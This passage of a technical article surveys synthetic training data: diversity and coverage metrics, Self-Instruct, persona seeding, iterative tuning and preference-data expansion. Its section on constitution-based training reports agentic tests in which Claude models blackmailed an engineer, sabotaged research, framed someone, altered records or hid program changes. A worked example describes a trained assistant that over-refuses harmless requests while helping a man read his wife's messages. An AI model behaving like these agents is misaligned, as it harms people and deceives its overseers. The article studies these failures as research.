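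A perfect generator would score about 97% here. It would leave a real message uncovered only when the five nearest points are all real, which has a probability of about (1/2)^5, or 3%. In Nishankar and colleagues' study, a second set of real scans from other patients scored 97.0%. Their diffusion model had the smallest distance of any generator they tested but covered only 38.4%.

Copying also produces excellent scores. Replacing half of the diffusion model's images with near-copies of the reference scans raised coverage to 98.2% and cut the distance by three quarters. A developer who uses the seeds as the reference would therefore reward a generator for repeating them.

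### Variety scores

*The Vendi Score* (2022) proposes a measure of the effective number of different examples in a set. It starts from a table of similarities between all n examples, divides the table by n and computes its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the score is 1 if all the examples are identical and n if all n are completely different. If the advice service counts all messages of the same kind as identical, the real mix of 98% ordinary messages and 2% houseboat messages scores 1.10. Losing the houseboat messages lowers the score to 1.00. A set in which half the messages are about houseboats scores 2.00, the maximum for two kinds, although it badly misrepresents the tenants.

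The score also depends on sample size. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) points out that a finite sample's score differs from that of the distribution it came from, so developers should compare equal numbers of real and generated examples.

The simplest measure of lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total, which falls as a text gets longer. Proskurina and colleagues used MTLD, which depends much less on length because it tracks how well that ratio is sustained through the text. At a temperature of 1.2, their generated continuations had a more varied vocabulary than human ones but were further from them in meaning. *SynAE* (2026), a framework for judging generated tests of AI agents, reports a similar trade-off: blanking out and refilling more of each real example made the set more diverse but less faithful. Vocabulary may also stay varied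 after a whole subject has disappeared from the data.

### Too few real examples

All these measures become unreliable when the real sample is small. Nishankar and colleagues got an average FID of 169.5 with 25 images and 67.3 with 500, using the same real data and generator. That difference is about as large as the one they found between their better and worse brain-scan generators.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran six pairs of realism and diversity measures through simple tests with known answers. Every measure failed the test that varied dataset size, and many scores were still changing at around 10,000 examples. None could reliably detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. They conclude that no existing measure can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. Salvy and colleagues designed their scores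 to answer that objection, so that a score of 0.4 means the data is as good as a set in which 40% of the examples are good. When they ran the same tests, their coverage score also failed the ones on dataset size.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, altered real data in known ways and checked which statistical tests detected the changes. With 780 examples on each side, they sorted the data into ten clusters and deleted half of the cluster whose removal moved the average least. Every distance they tried, including FID, usually failed to detect this deletion. When they moved 2% of the points in one collection of folk music, no method detected the change in more than 2 of 20 runs, and chance alone would produce about one detection.

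The advice service would do no better with 200 held-out messages, of which about four would concern houseboats. Losing that group should lower coverage from 97% to 95%, but the random error in the score is more than one point. A developer can test whether a measure detects a missing group by removing a known group from a real sample of the same size and checking whether the score changes. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski recommend that anyone who reports one of these distances also state the sample size and which changes the distance can detect at that size.

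### Training with and without the generated data

The decisive test is to train one classifier on the seeds alone, one on the seeds with the best simple remedy, such as oversampling, and one on the seeds plus the generated data. All three should get the same amount of training and tuning. Otherwise, the classifier trained on 20,000 messages may score higher because it took a hundred times as many training steps. The developer then compares all three on the same held-out real messages, separately for each group.

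One run of each is not enough, because results vary with the random choices made in training. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points. Averaging five runs of each reduces it to 1.3. Ideally, each run also uses a newly generated dataset, since another sample from the generator might have helped less. More runs do not reduce the uncertainty from a small test set.

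The required test size depends on the difference the developer wants to detect. Suppose the classifier gets 75% of dictated messages right without the generated data and 80% with it. If each classifier has its own test sample, the number of real dictated messages needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25] / 0.05² ≈ 1,100.

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Testing both classifiers on the same messages takes fewer, because only the messages that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison:

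n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share that exactly one classifier gets right) / 0.05².

If the new classifier corrects errors on 10% of the messages and introduces new errors on 5%, that share is 15%, and about 470 messages are enough. The other rows of the table also use 5% for new errors.

| Accuracy in the group | Messages per classifier, separate samples | Messages in total, same sample |
|---|---|---|
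| 75% to 80% | 1,100 | 470 |
| 70% to 80% | 290 | 157 |
| 60% to 80% | 80 | 59 |

These 470 messages all come from one group. Dictated messages are 10% of the total, so a random sample would need 4,700 messages to include 470 of them. For houseboats, it would need 23,500. It takes less work to search for messages from each group directly, then weight the groups by their target shares when calculating overall accuracy. Even so, the shortage of real data that led the developer to generate more often leaves too few real examples for testing.

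A small test can also miss harm. With 50 houseboat messages and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. If the generated data lowers accuracy by 8 points, the drop will probably not be statistically significant, and a developer may conclude that accuracy didn't change.

### When the goal is an estimate

Researchers sometimes add generated rows to a dataset to estimate a quantity, with no classifier involved. Suppose the advice service wants to know what share of its clients are behind with the rent. In 200 real cases the share is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 6.8 points. If somebody adds 19,800 generated cases and counts them as real, the formula gives plus or minus 0.7 points, even though the added cases contain no new information about the clients. If the generator reproduces the share in its seeds, the narrower interval will contain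 the true share only about 15% of the time.

Kulynych and colleagues discuss a proposal to add generated patients to clinical trials that recruit too few real ones. Its proponents tested it on completed trials, where they could compare the results with the full data. In a trial that has actually recruited too few patients, nobody knows the treatment's true effect, so the results can't be checked against it.

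Prediction-powered inference is a valid way to use machine-made values. It needs a small set of real cases with trusted labels and a large set of real cases without them. A model predicts all the labels, and the small set shows how far the predictions are off on average:

estimate = average prediction in the large set + average of (true label − prediction) in the small set.

Suppose the service has 10,000 unlabelled messages and a model marks 34% of them as urgent. Among 200 messages that staff have labelled, the model marks 62 as urgent and the staff mark 72. The model misses 15 urgent messages and raises 5 false alarms, so it undercounts urgent messages by 10, or 5 percentage points. Adding this to 34% gives a corrected estimate of 39%.

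Its uncertainty comes mostly from the correction:

variance = variance of the predictions / 10,000 + variance of the errors / 200.

This gives an interval of about 4.4 points either way, compared with 6.7 for the 200 labels alone. Matching that without the model would take about 450 labels, but the gain depends on the model's accuracy. If the model were wrong on 30% of the messages instead of 10%, the basic method would give an interval of 7.6 points, wider than without the model. A later version, PPI++, gives poor predictions less weight.

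Kulynych and colleagues describe further limits of the method. It covers means, quantiles and some regressions, but not arbitrary analyses. It fills in missing labels for real cases, and research on guarantees for wholly generated cases has only just begun. The small labelled set must also represent the target. If the set contains no messages from relatives, the correction will reflect only the model's errors on tenants' messages.

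### The order of checks, and when to stop

For a classifier, the checks should run from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Before generating, take the groups and their target shares from the audit, and set the smallest improvement worth having and the largest acceptable drop in any group.
2. Count each group in the finished set. If one is missing, go back to the generator or the filter before training anything.
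3. Measure coverage by group against held-out real examples, and compare it with the score of a second real sample of the same size, if there is one.
4. Train with and without the generated data, over several runs, alongside the simple baselines.

The developer should reject the generated set if it fails to beat the best baseline by the chosen amount, or if accuracy in any group falls by more than the acceptable amount. If a group's test sample is too small to rule out such a drop, the set has not passed, and the developer needs to either get more real examples from that group or do without the generated data.

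The number of attempts also needs a limit, because a useless set will occasionally pass by luck. If each useless set has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than the baseline, the chance that at least one of ten does is 22%. A reasonable rule is to stop after three failures and spend the remaining money collecting real data. A set that passes on the second or third attempt should have to pass again on real examples not used in the earlier tests.

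## Writing alignment instructions and demonstrations from a few seeds

The tenants' advice service can list the kinds of message it receives and check each one. A company training a general assistant has no such list, because users may ask for anything. Its generator has to produce the tasks as well as the examples, and the kinds of request it leaves out may go unnoticed.

### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, introduced the method that many later projects adapted. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. They then used GPT-3, a language model with no training in following instructions, to write more:

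1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two generated, and puts them in a prompt for new ones.
2. GPT-3 labels each new instruction as a classification task (such as sorting reviews into good and bad) or something else.
3. GPT-3 writes an input and an answer. For classification tasks it lists the possible answers first, then writes an input to fit each.
4. A filter drops instructions whose wording is too close to one already in the pool. It also drops any that contain words such as "image" or "graph", because GPT-3 could not process pictures.
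5. The survivors join the pool, and the cycle repeats.

The pool grew to 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on them raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human annotations and private user data, scored 40.8.

One of the researchers then checked 200 of the instructions, with one example for each.

| Question | Yes |
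|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the answer correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

Sampling error alone puts the last figure between about 47% and 61%. Wang and colleagues argue that flawed examples still help, because most have the right format or are partly correct. Their experiments suggest that better answers would have helped more. Performance almost stopped improving beyond 16,000 instructions, but rose by 10% when they had a stronger model rewrite the answers to the same instructions.

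### Where the errors enter

The six human-written examples in every prompt keep the generated tasks from drifting away from the human-written ones. If the program had drawn all eight examples at random from the finished pool, only about 3% of prompts would have contained any human-written task. But every prompt takes its six from the same 175 tasks. Topics outside those tasks have to come from GPT-3's training text, and Wang and colleagues expected the gains to be largest for requests that are common in that text and smallest for unusual ones.

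Projects that reuse a seed set can inherit its gaps. *REFINE-AF* (2025) starts from the same 175 tasks, so it inherits any gaps their writers left in 2022. Other gaps are deliberate. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) includes a prompt for generating instructions that a short program can check, and the prompt excludes writing style, metaphor and translation. Scoring the seeds can also favour some subjects. In *SeDi-Instruct* (2025), examples of low-scoring seeds include sorting numbers and writing search patterns, while writing a recommendation letter scores high. Keeping only high-scoring seeds could therefore produce a model that writes good letters but is poor at sorting.

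The order of generation affects the labels. When GPT-3 wrote the input first for a task such as finding grammar mistakes, it usually wrote a correct sentence, so nearly every answer would have been "no mistake". Wang and colleagues therefore had it write the answer first.

Generated instructions also tend to copy the style of the seeds, and a model that has seen only one style may depend on it. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) report in *NeMo Data Designer* that the scores of early versions of Nvidia's Nemotron models on identical questions differed by up to 15 percentage points depending on the wording of the prompt. Nvidia varied 50 combinations of handwritten introductions and answer formats in six ways, including tone, length and order, and mixed the results into the training data. This roughly halved the variation in scores.

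The duplicate filter compares wording, using a measure called ROUGE-L:

similarity = 2 × (longest sequence of words that both share, in order) / (total words in both).

Wang and colleagues rejected a new instruction if its similarity to any existing one was 0.7 or more. Suppose the pool contains "How do I blow up a bridge?" The harmless question "How do I blow up a balloon?" shares six of its seven words, in order, so its similarity is 12/14, or 0.86, and the filter removes it. "What is the best way to demolish a viaduct with explosives?" is nearly the same dangerous request as the first, but it shares only the word "a" with it, so it scores 0.11 and stays in the pool.

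### Seeding from documents, topics and personas

Real documents offer a wider range of subjects than 175 handwritten tasks. *SelfCodeAlign* (2024) starts from Python functions on public code sites. A language model lists the programming concepts in each function and writes a new exercise about them, at a difficulty the program picks at random. The exercises cover many concepts that a team of researchers would not have listed. However, the project uses only functions with a written description, so it probably under-represents the habits of programmers who don't document their code.

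*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2025) describes Web Reconstruction, a method that needs no seed tasks. It uses a web page either as material for an instruction, such as a request to rewrite the page, or as an answer for which a model writes a question. Gaps in the resulting data then depend on what people publish, which differs from what they ask an assistant.

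*Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026), a Romanian project, shows how large that difference can be. Rotaru wanted training data about subjects that Romanians discuss, because translated English data brings English topics and conventions with it. Rotaru recovered about 500,000 possible titles from the addresses of Romanian web pages and kept about 100,000 that named a recognisable subject, such as the right to paid annual leave. The language model GPT-OSS-120B expanded each title into a short passage and then into an article of about 2,500 characters. It then used these texts to write both the user's requests and the assistant's replies.

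Web titles rarely resemble small talk or nonsensical questions, so the topic seeds produced too few short factual questions, unanswerable requests, casual conversations, step-by-step exchanges, questions about the assistant's identity and simple sums. Rotaru had to identify these types and have the model generate them without seeds.

The final set has 178,502 entries, but Rotaru set no quotas and sorted the entries into categories only afterwards. Advice on personal relationships has 10,656 entries, while many other combinations of subject and task have a few dozen. Economics and finance also have few entries. The method fixes the shortage of local topics but creates an accuracy problem, because the model supplied most of the facts in the articles and nobody checked them.

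Early versions of the assistant also had trouble changing tasks. After a short factual answer, they kept giving short answers even when the user asked for a long text. Rotaru suspected that each training conversation contained only one type of task, and added conversations that mixed them. There was no comparison with an otherwise identical model, so the benefit is uncertain.

Personas address a different gap, the range of people who ask. A persona is a short description of an invented person. The developer puts it in the prompt, then asks for a request that this person might make. If a language model invents the personas, they reflect the model's demographic biases, as *The Personality Trap* found. Greco and colleagues report that an American population invented this way did not even have the right spread of ages. To avoid this, Nvidia draws characteristics such as age, sex, education and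 place from census statistics, then has a model write the description.

That corrects the mix of people on the characteristics in the census tables, but not the model's ideas about them. 70-year-old farmers may appear in the right proportion, and the model may still write them questions only about tractors. Nvidia's ten regional collections also represent only about 2.4 billion people, well under half the world.

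Japan's NTT DATA used these personas to expand 450 legal examples to more than 138,000, and its model's accuracy on legal questions rose from 15.3% to 79.3%. Greco and colleagues give no result for training on the 450 examples alone, so it is unclear how much the personas contributed. They also warn that quality filters can undo a careful plan. One of Nvidia's own projects rejected 68% of 300,000 generated database queries.

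### Repeating instruction tuning

Some pipelines adapt each round of data to the model's weaknesses. Lion, also in Jiang's thesis, identifies instructions that a small model handles badly and has a larger model write more hard ones. This fixes a common problem with generated data, that most of it is too easy. But Lion can't reveal a weakness on a kind of task that is missing from the pool.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on accumulated generated data. The model got better at school maths problems about money, which it already handled well, and worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak.

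Their remedy, KITE, starts each round by tagging the training problems with the skills they require and estimating which skills the model lacks. The model then writes 2,000 new problems aimed at those skills, with a sampling rule that favours less likely tokens:

new probability ∝ p × rank^0.75,

where the most probable token has rank 1. Three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 45%, 38% and 17%. The rule multiplies the weight of the 10,000th token by 1,000, so the output needs careful selection afterwards.

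For that selection, the model answers every new problem ten times. If nearly all the answers agree, the problem is probably too easy, and if they vary widely, it may be too hard for the model. KITE excludes the 20% of problems whose answers disagree least and the 20% whose answers disagree most, then takes 500 from the rest. GPT-5 mini checks and supplies the answers. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on these problems, the real examples and the data from all earlier rounds.

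The table shows average accuracy over four reasoning benchmarks after five rounds.

| Model | Original | Human data only | Self-Instruct | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.10% | 71.92% | 71.45% | 72.86% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.54% | 60.70% | 60.04% | 61.52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.32% | 47.48% | 46.70% | 48.44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.45% | 44.55% | 43.90% | 45.23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.22% | 58.45% | 57.56% | 59.19% |

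For every model, adding ordinary Self-Instruct data gave worse results than using the human data alone. KITE beat the human data by 0.7 to 1.0 points. The gain was clearest on school maths, and Luo and colleagues claim no significant gain on the hardest science questions. When they ran Llama 3.2 3B for nine rounds, its scores kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts. Targeting the weaknesses mattered most. Without it, Llama 3 8B averaged 43.2%, slightly below the original model.

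The real data, the fresh copy and the outside verifier all protect this loop, so its success does not show that a model can keep improving on its own output alone. Luo and colleagues argue that the verifier can't explain KITE's advantage, because the other generated datasets used it too. But KITE selects problems on which the model is unsure, which is where a stronger model's answers teach it the most. They also did not remeasure the individual skills after using KITE, so it is unknown whether the weak ones recovered.

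Personality traits seem less likely to grow than the gap in skills. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then fine-tuned fresh copies on each generation's output. They counted a trait as amplified if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth round or later. This happened in 12 of the 270 runs that used free-form documents for training.

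Very small seed sets gave erratic results. With 24 seeds and 30 or 40 generated examples per round, the superstitious optimism grew until the answers were mostly lucky emojis. With 26 seeds, it almost vanished by the sixth round. Larger sets usually kept a trait roughly constant, in one case for 20 rounds. The exception was training one model continuously on preferences for its own answers, which reliably strengthened some traits. Roe and colleagues measured traits that appear in answers to everybody, so their result doesn't rule out a growing difference between groups, such as the one Proskurina and colleagues found in biographies.

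### Starting from written principles

A developer can also start from a document that describes how the model should behave, which companies call a specification or constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used one after its Claude 4 models failed tests set in fictional companies. In these tests, a model working as an agent could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to a coverage gap, because nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chat, whereas the tests let the model act through software tools.

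They generated several kinds of demonstration and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on each.

| Generated demonstrations | Amount, in tokens | Misaligned actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model behaves well in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
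| The model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

The model learned much more from explanations of why an action was right than from examples of good behaviour alone, which taught it little even when the situations closely matched the tests. The advice data came from splitting the constitution into sections, generating a dilemma for each, and having Claude answer it and then rewrite the answer with the relevant section in view. Omitting the rewrite removed almost all the benefit, so the choice of dilemmas alone was not enough.

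The advice data also generalised better. A model trained on it did best on a broader automated assessment, while training on situations like the tests improved test results more than results elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their data on the same tests, so part of the best version's advantage may come from selection.

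An alternative to demonstrations is to train on generated documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave well. In other experiments, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the stories did not need to involve blackmail.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, suggest that such documents help because a few demonstrations fit many possible rules, and the documents influence which one the model learns. They trained two copies of a model on generated documents that explained an assistant's preference for some cheeses over others. One copy's documents attributed this preference to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed these cheese preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and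 transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

In workplace tests like Anthropic's, combining documents with demonstrations cut misaligned actions from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for another. Demonstrations with written-out reasoning but no documents left the rates at 48% and 14%. But with enough of those demonstrations, the second model did about as well without the documents.

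A pipeline that works through a constitution section by section will probably generate nothing about subjects that have no section. The model may also misapply the rules that do exist. After training on five bare rules, one of Li and colleagues' models misused its safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind the original five reduced it to 2%.

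No set of principles or tests has covered every situation so far. A follow-up from Anthropic describes failures in newly explored settings, including agents that altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript.

### Refusals grown from 50 seeds

Suppose a chain of hardware shops wants its assistant to refuse dangerous requests. The developer writes 50 demonstrations, 25 of harmful requests with a refusal and 25 of harmless requests with a helpful answer. The developer thinks of harmful requests by starting from words such as "kill", "poison" and "blow up", so all 25 contain an alarming word. None of the harmless requests does. A language model then generates 10,000 demonstrations from the 50 seeds.

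| | With an alarming word | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 4,600 | 400 |
| Harmless, answered | 20 | 4,980 |

The generator's training text surely includes harmless uses of alarming words, such as killing moss or blowing up air beds, but the examples in its prompt steer it away from writing requests like these. The wording filter may remove the few it does write, as it removed the balloon request. An assistant that refused every request containing an alarming word would match 95.8% of these demonstrations, so training on them does little to teach it a subtler rule.

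The developer then tests the trained assistant on real requests, 100 of each kind.

| | Refused, with an alarming word | Refused, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99% | 25% |
| Harmless requests | 70% | 1% |

The assistant won't explain how to kill moss on a patio, but it tells a man how to read his wife's messages without her knowing. An overall score would hide both problems. If 1% of real requests are harmful, 40% of those are calmly worded, and 4% of harmless requests contain an alarming word, the assistant handles about 96% of requests correctly.

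An audit of the seeds would have found the cause before generation began. Counting the 50 seeds by harm and wording gives 25 harmful requests with an alarming word, 25 harmless requests without one, and none of the other two combinations. The lack of harmless requests with an alarming word could be chance, since 25 random harmless requests would contain no such word 36% of the time. But 25 random harmful requests would all contain one only about once in 350,000 attempts, so the way the developer thought them up must be responsible.

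To repair the data, the developer needs real seeds for both empty cells. Customers' emails can supply questions about moss and wasps, and staff who handle complaints may know of harmful requests in polite language. The developer should keep some of each for testing, then specify the harm and the wording in every generation prompt, much as Wang and colleagues chose the answer before generating the input. The duplicate filter should compare meaning instead of wording. If the developer adds only the harmless requests, the assistant may start to help with moss, but it will still help with politely worded harmful requests, such as the man's request to read his wife's messages.

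## Expanding a small set of human preferences

Developers usually use preference pairs to teach an assistant how to choose between acceptable answers to the requests it shouldn't refuse. A language model can generate a pair's prompt, its two candidate answers and its label, and a minority's preference can disappear from any of the three.

Suppose a bereavement charity wants an assistant for the people who write to it, of whom 90% want secular comfort and 10% want an answer that draws on their faith. Its users have labelled 2,000 pairs of answers, and the charity wants to expand the set to 60,000. If none of the new prompts is about grief, the new pairs won't capture the difference between the two groups. If both answers to a prompt are secular, a religious user can only pick the better-written one. And if a model supplies the label, it may choose the secular answer because that was preferred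 in most of the seed pairs.

Missing prompts are much the same problem as missing instructions. Candidates and labels need methods of their own.

### Candidates that are too alike

Developers usually sample the candidate answers independently, from one language model or several. Suppose the charity's model mentions faith in 5% of its answers about grief. The probability that exactly one of two independent answers mentions faith is then 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. Out of 1,000 pairs, 95 offer a choice between a religious and a secular answer, and about 10 of those go to a user who wants the religious one. The other 905 pairs provide no evidence about this preference, whoever labels them.

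Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether real models vary enough. For each of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, they prepared one balanced answer and two that took opposite sides on a question of values. Most prompts concerned the two main dimensions of the World Values Survey, which are traditional against secular-rational values and survival (economic and physical security) against self-expression. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each saw 20 prompts and chose among the three answers and a standard one from Llama 3.3 70B. Then 21 language models answered the same prompts freely, and a GPT-4o judge placed their answers on the same scales.

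In every country, people's choices centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in all directions. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side, and Zhang and colleagues report that they matched only 41% of people's preferences. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model on both scales, excluding the times they chose the Llama answer, so it does not mean that the other 59% disliked the models' answers. The lean towards secular and self-expression values was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

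Annotators usually see at most four answers at once, so the results for sets of four are directly relevant to data collection. When a model independently wrote four answers to each prompt, at least one expressed traditional values for 15% of the prompts, and at least one expressed survival values for 30%. Raising the temperature did not reliably help.

Sampling from more models also adds less variety than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that different models often chose the same wrong answer.

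As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which drawing one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking one model for four responses at once "that represent diverse values". Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the prompt named neither.

They then tested whether training could pick up the difference, using prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset in which many conversations concern values. A GPT-4o-based judge stood in for people with a particular set of values and always chose the candidate closer to those values. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers, which were sampled from 21 models, beat their untuned versions only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing about the values. Models fine-tuned on negatively correlated answers from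 a single model won around 70% to 90% of the time.

The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the win rates do not measure how satisfied real people would be. Comparing the sets of candidates is still informative because the same judge scored them all, but it does not show whether traditional people would want the answers a model produces as traditional. A religious user offered a clumsy sermon may well prefer the secular answer, and the label would again hide what the user actually wanted. The charity could check for this by letting users reject all the answers and say why.

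Zhang and colleagues used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so it is possible to see where people disagree. Most preference datasets have one label per prompt, so disagreements can't be told apart from mistakes.

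### Letting the model label its own answers

*Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts from 2,000 labelled pairs and has the model label the rest. It trains the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model.

1. Train the starting model on the 2,000 seed pairs.
2. Have it write two answers to each of several thousand new prompts.
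3. Score each answer by how much training has raised its probability: score = 0.1 × log(probability now / probability under the starting model). The answer with the higher score gets the "better" label.
4. Soften the labels of the 10% of pairs about which the model is least confident, so that they count 90% one way and 10% the other.
5. Train on the new pairs, then repeat with fresh prompts. The three rounds used 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000.

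Suppose training has made one answer eight times as probable as before and the other twice as probable. The gap between their scores is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a person would prefer the first. The label marks the first answer as the winner without recording how close the two were, and unless the pair is among the least confident 10%, training treats that label like any other.

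Stackelberg Self-Annotation, Chu and colleagues' method, adds a safeguard against wrong labels. In each round, it finds the most damaging way to shift the score gaps by a small average amount and trains the model against it. Chu and colleagues prove that small shifts do limited harm, and they recommend an average shift of 0.01 points. Suppose every pair has a gap of 2 points, but the model has labelled all the religious users' pairs, 10% of the total, the wrong way round. Correcting them would move a tenth of the gaps by 4 points, from 2 to −2. The average shift would be 0.4 points, 40 times what the proof covers.

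He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, apply the same idea to a model that only judges answers. They train it on a labelled fraction of the data, use it to label the rest, keep the labels it gives at least 80% probability, and retrain.

The first two rows of the table give win rates against GPT-4, adjusted for answer length. The last two give accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a model picks the better of two answers.

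| Method and model | Labels supplied | Those labels alone | After self-labelling | All labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread Preference Annotation, Mistral 7B | 2,000 (3.3%) | 9.0% | 15.4% | 11.8% |
| Stackelberg Self-Annotation, Mistral 7B | 2,000 (3.3%) | 9.0% | 24.4% | 11.8% |
| Semi-supervised reward model, Gemma 2B | 175,000 (25%) | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Semi-supervised reward model, Llama 3 8B | 43,750 (6%) | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

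These gains are large, but the first two rows are weak evidence about human preferences. Both papers describe their seeds as human-labelled, but the seeds come from UltraFeedback, which *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists among the datasets that language models labelled. A language model also judges the win rates. Since none of the labels came from humans, the experiments show that a model can extend another model's preferences from 2,000 examples to 60,000.

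Part of the improvement came from longer responses. When Kim and colleagues applied their method to Llama 3 8B, its unadjusted win rate rose from 25.4% with training on the seeds alone to 34.8%. After adjusting for length, it rose from 24.2% to 25.0%.

Chu and colleagues also reversed a quarter of the seed labels and ran their method again. Mistral's adjusted win rate on the benchmark fell from 26.9% to 19.7%, as expected, but Llama 3's rose from 33.3% to 43.7%. They suggest that the noise kept the model from overfitting to the seeds. Even so, a score that can rise after a quarter of the labels are reversed is a poor guide to whether a model has learned what the labellers wanted.

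### What a confidence filter removes

Filtering by confidence makes sense if low confidence means a wrong label. It can also mean that the seeds contain few cases of that kind. Suppose a pool contains 10% minority cases, such as pairs from the charity's religious users, and the filter keeps 80% of the majority cases and 20% of the minority ones. The minority's share of what remains is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.02 / 0.74 = 2.7%.

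A second round at the same rates would leave 0.7%. The minority cases that remain are also unlikely to be typical. The model is most confident where religious and secular users want the same thing, such as a correct telephone number, so the pairs on which the two groups differ are dropped first.

An average score can rise while this happens. He and colleagues also tried their method on PairRM, a small existing preference model, without giving it any new labels. Its average on RewardBench rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, mostly because its safety score rose from 39.8% to 88.9%. Its score on the Chat Hard category fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, so it chose the worse answer more often than the better one. He and colleagues explain that the ordinary chat questions favor longer answers and the hard ones favor shorter answers, and that a small model has trouble satisfying both. Llama 3 8B had the same trouble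 in its last round, when its average rose by 1.4 points and its Chat Hard score fell by almost 5.

RewardBench reports these categories separately, but it has no category for people who disagree with the majority, because each of its pairs has a single correct answer. A model that always sides with the majority therefore gets a perfect score on matters of taste.

More recent work gives each user a separate filter. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from a few labelled pairs per user and a large shared pool of unlabelled single answers. SSPO, a method from 2025, had already used such answers, but with one threshold for all users. *PerSPL* instead uses each user's labelled pairs to estimate how likely that user is to prefer an answer with a given score. The same answer can then count as good for one user and bad for another, and the method leaves out answers in between.

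This works only if scores from different prompts are comparable, and ordinary preference training does not ensure that. A model might score two answers 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, yet the rejected answer to the first prompt scores far above the preferred answer to the second. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the average of each pair towards zero, which would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5. The unlabelled answers lowered accuracy for users in the training data by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty, and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it.

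The method had the highest average accuracy of those tested on four benchmarks. On real conversations from Chatbot Arena, it predicted 81.0% of new users' choices from 12 labelled pairs each, compared with 78.4% for the next-best method, but the test included only 19 new users. Xu and colleagues measured the contribution of the unlabelled answers separately on two benchmarks, where it improved accuracy for new users by 0 to 0.6 points. Personal thresholds prevent the majority from setting the standard for everyone, but each user still has to label some examples first.

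### Where expansion has worked best

The strongest evidence for expansion comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept the 26 million they judged reliable. Annotators first verified a small "gold" set, using search engines to check facts and running code to test it. The team then tested a reward model trained on machine-labelled pairs against the gold set. For each gold pair the model got wrong, the program fetched eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. It fetched fewer for pairs the model got right with less than full confidence. Several language models labelled the fetched pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, the process ran on tens of millions of pairs without further human work.

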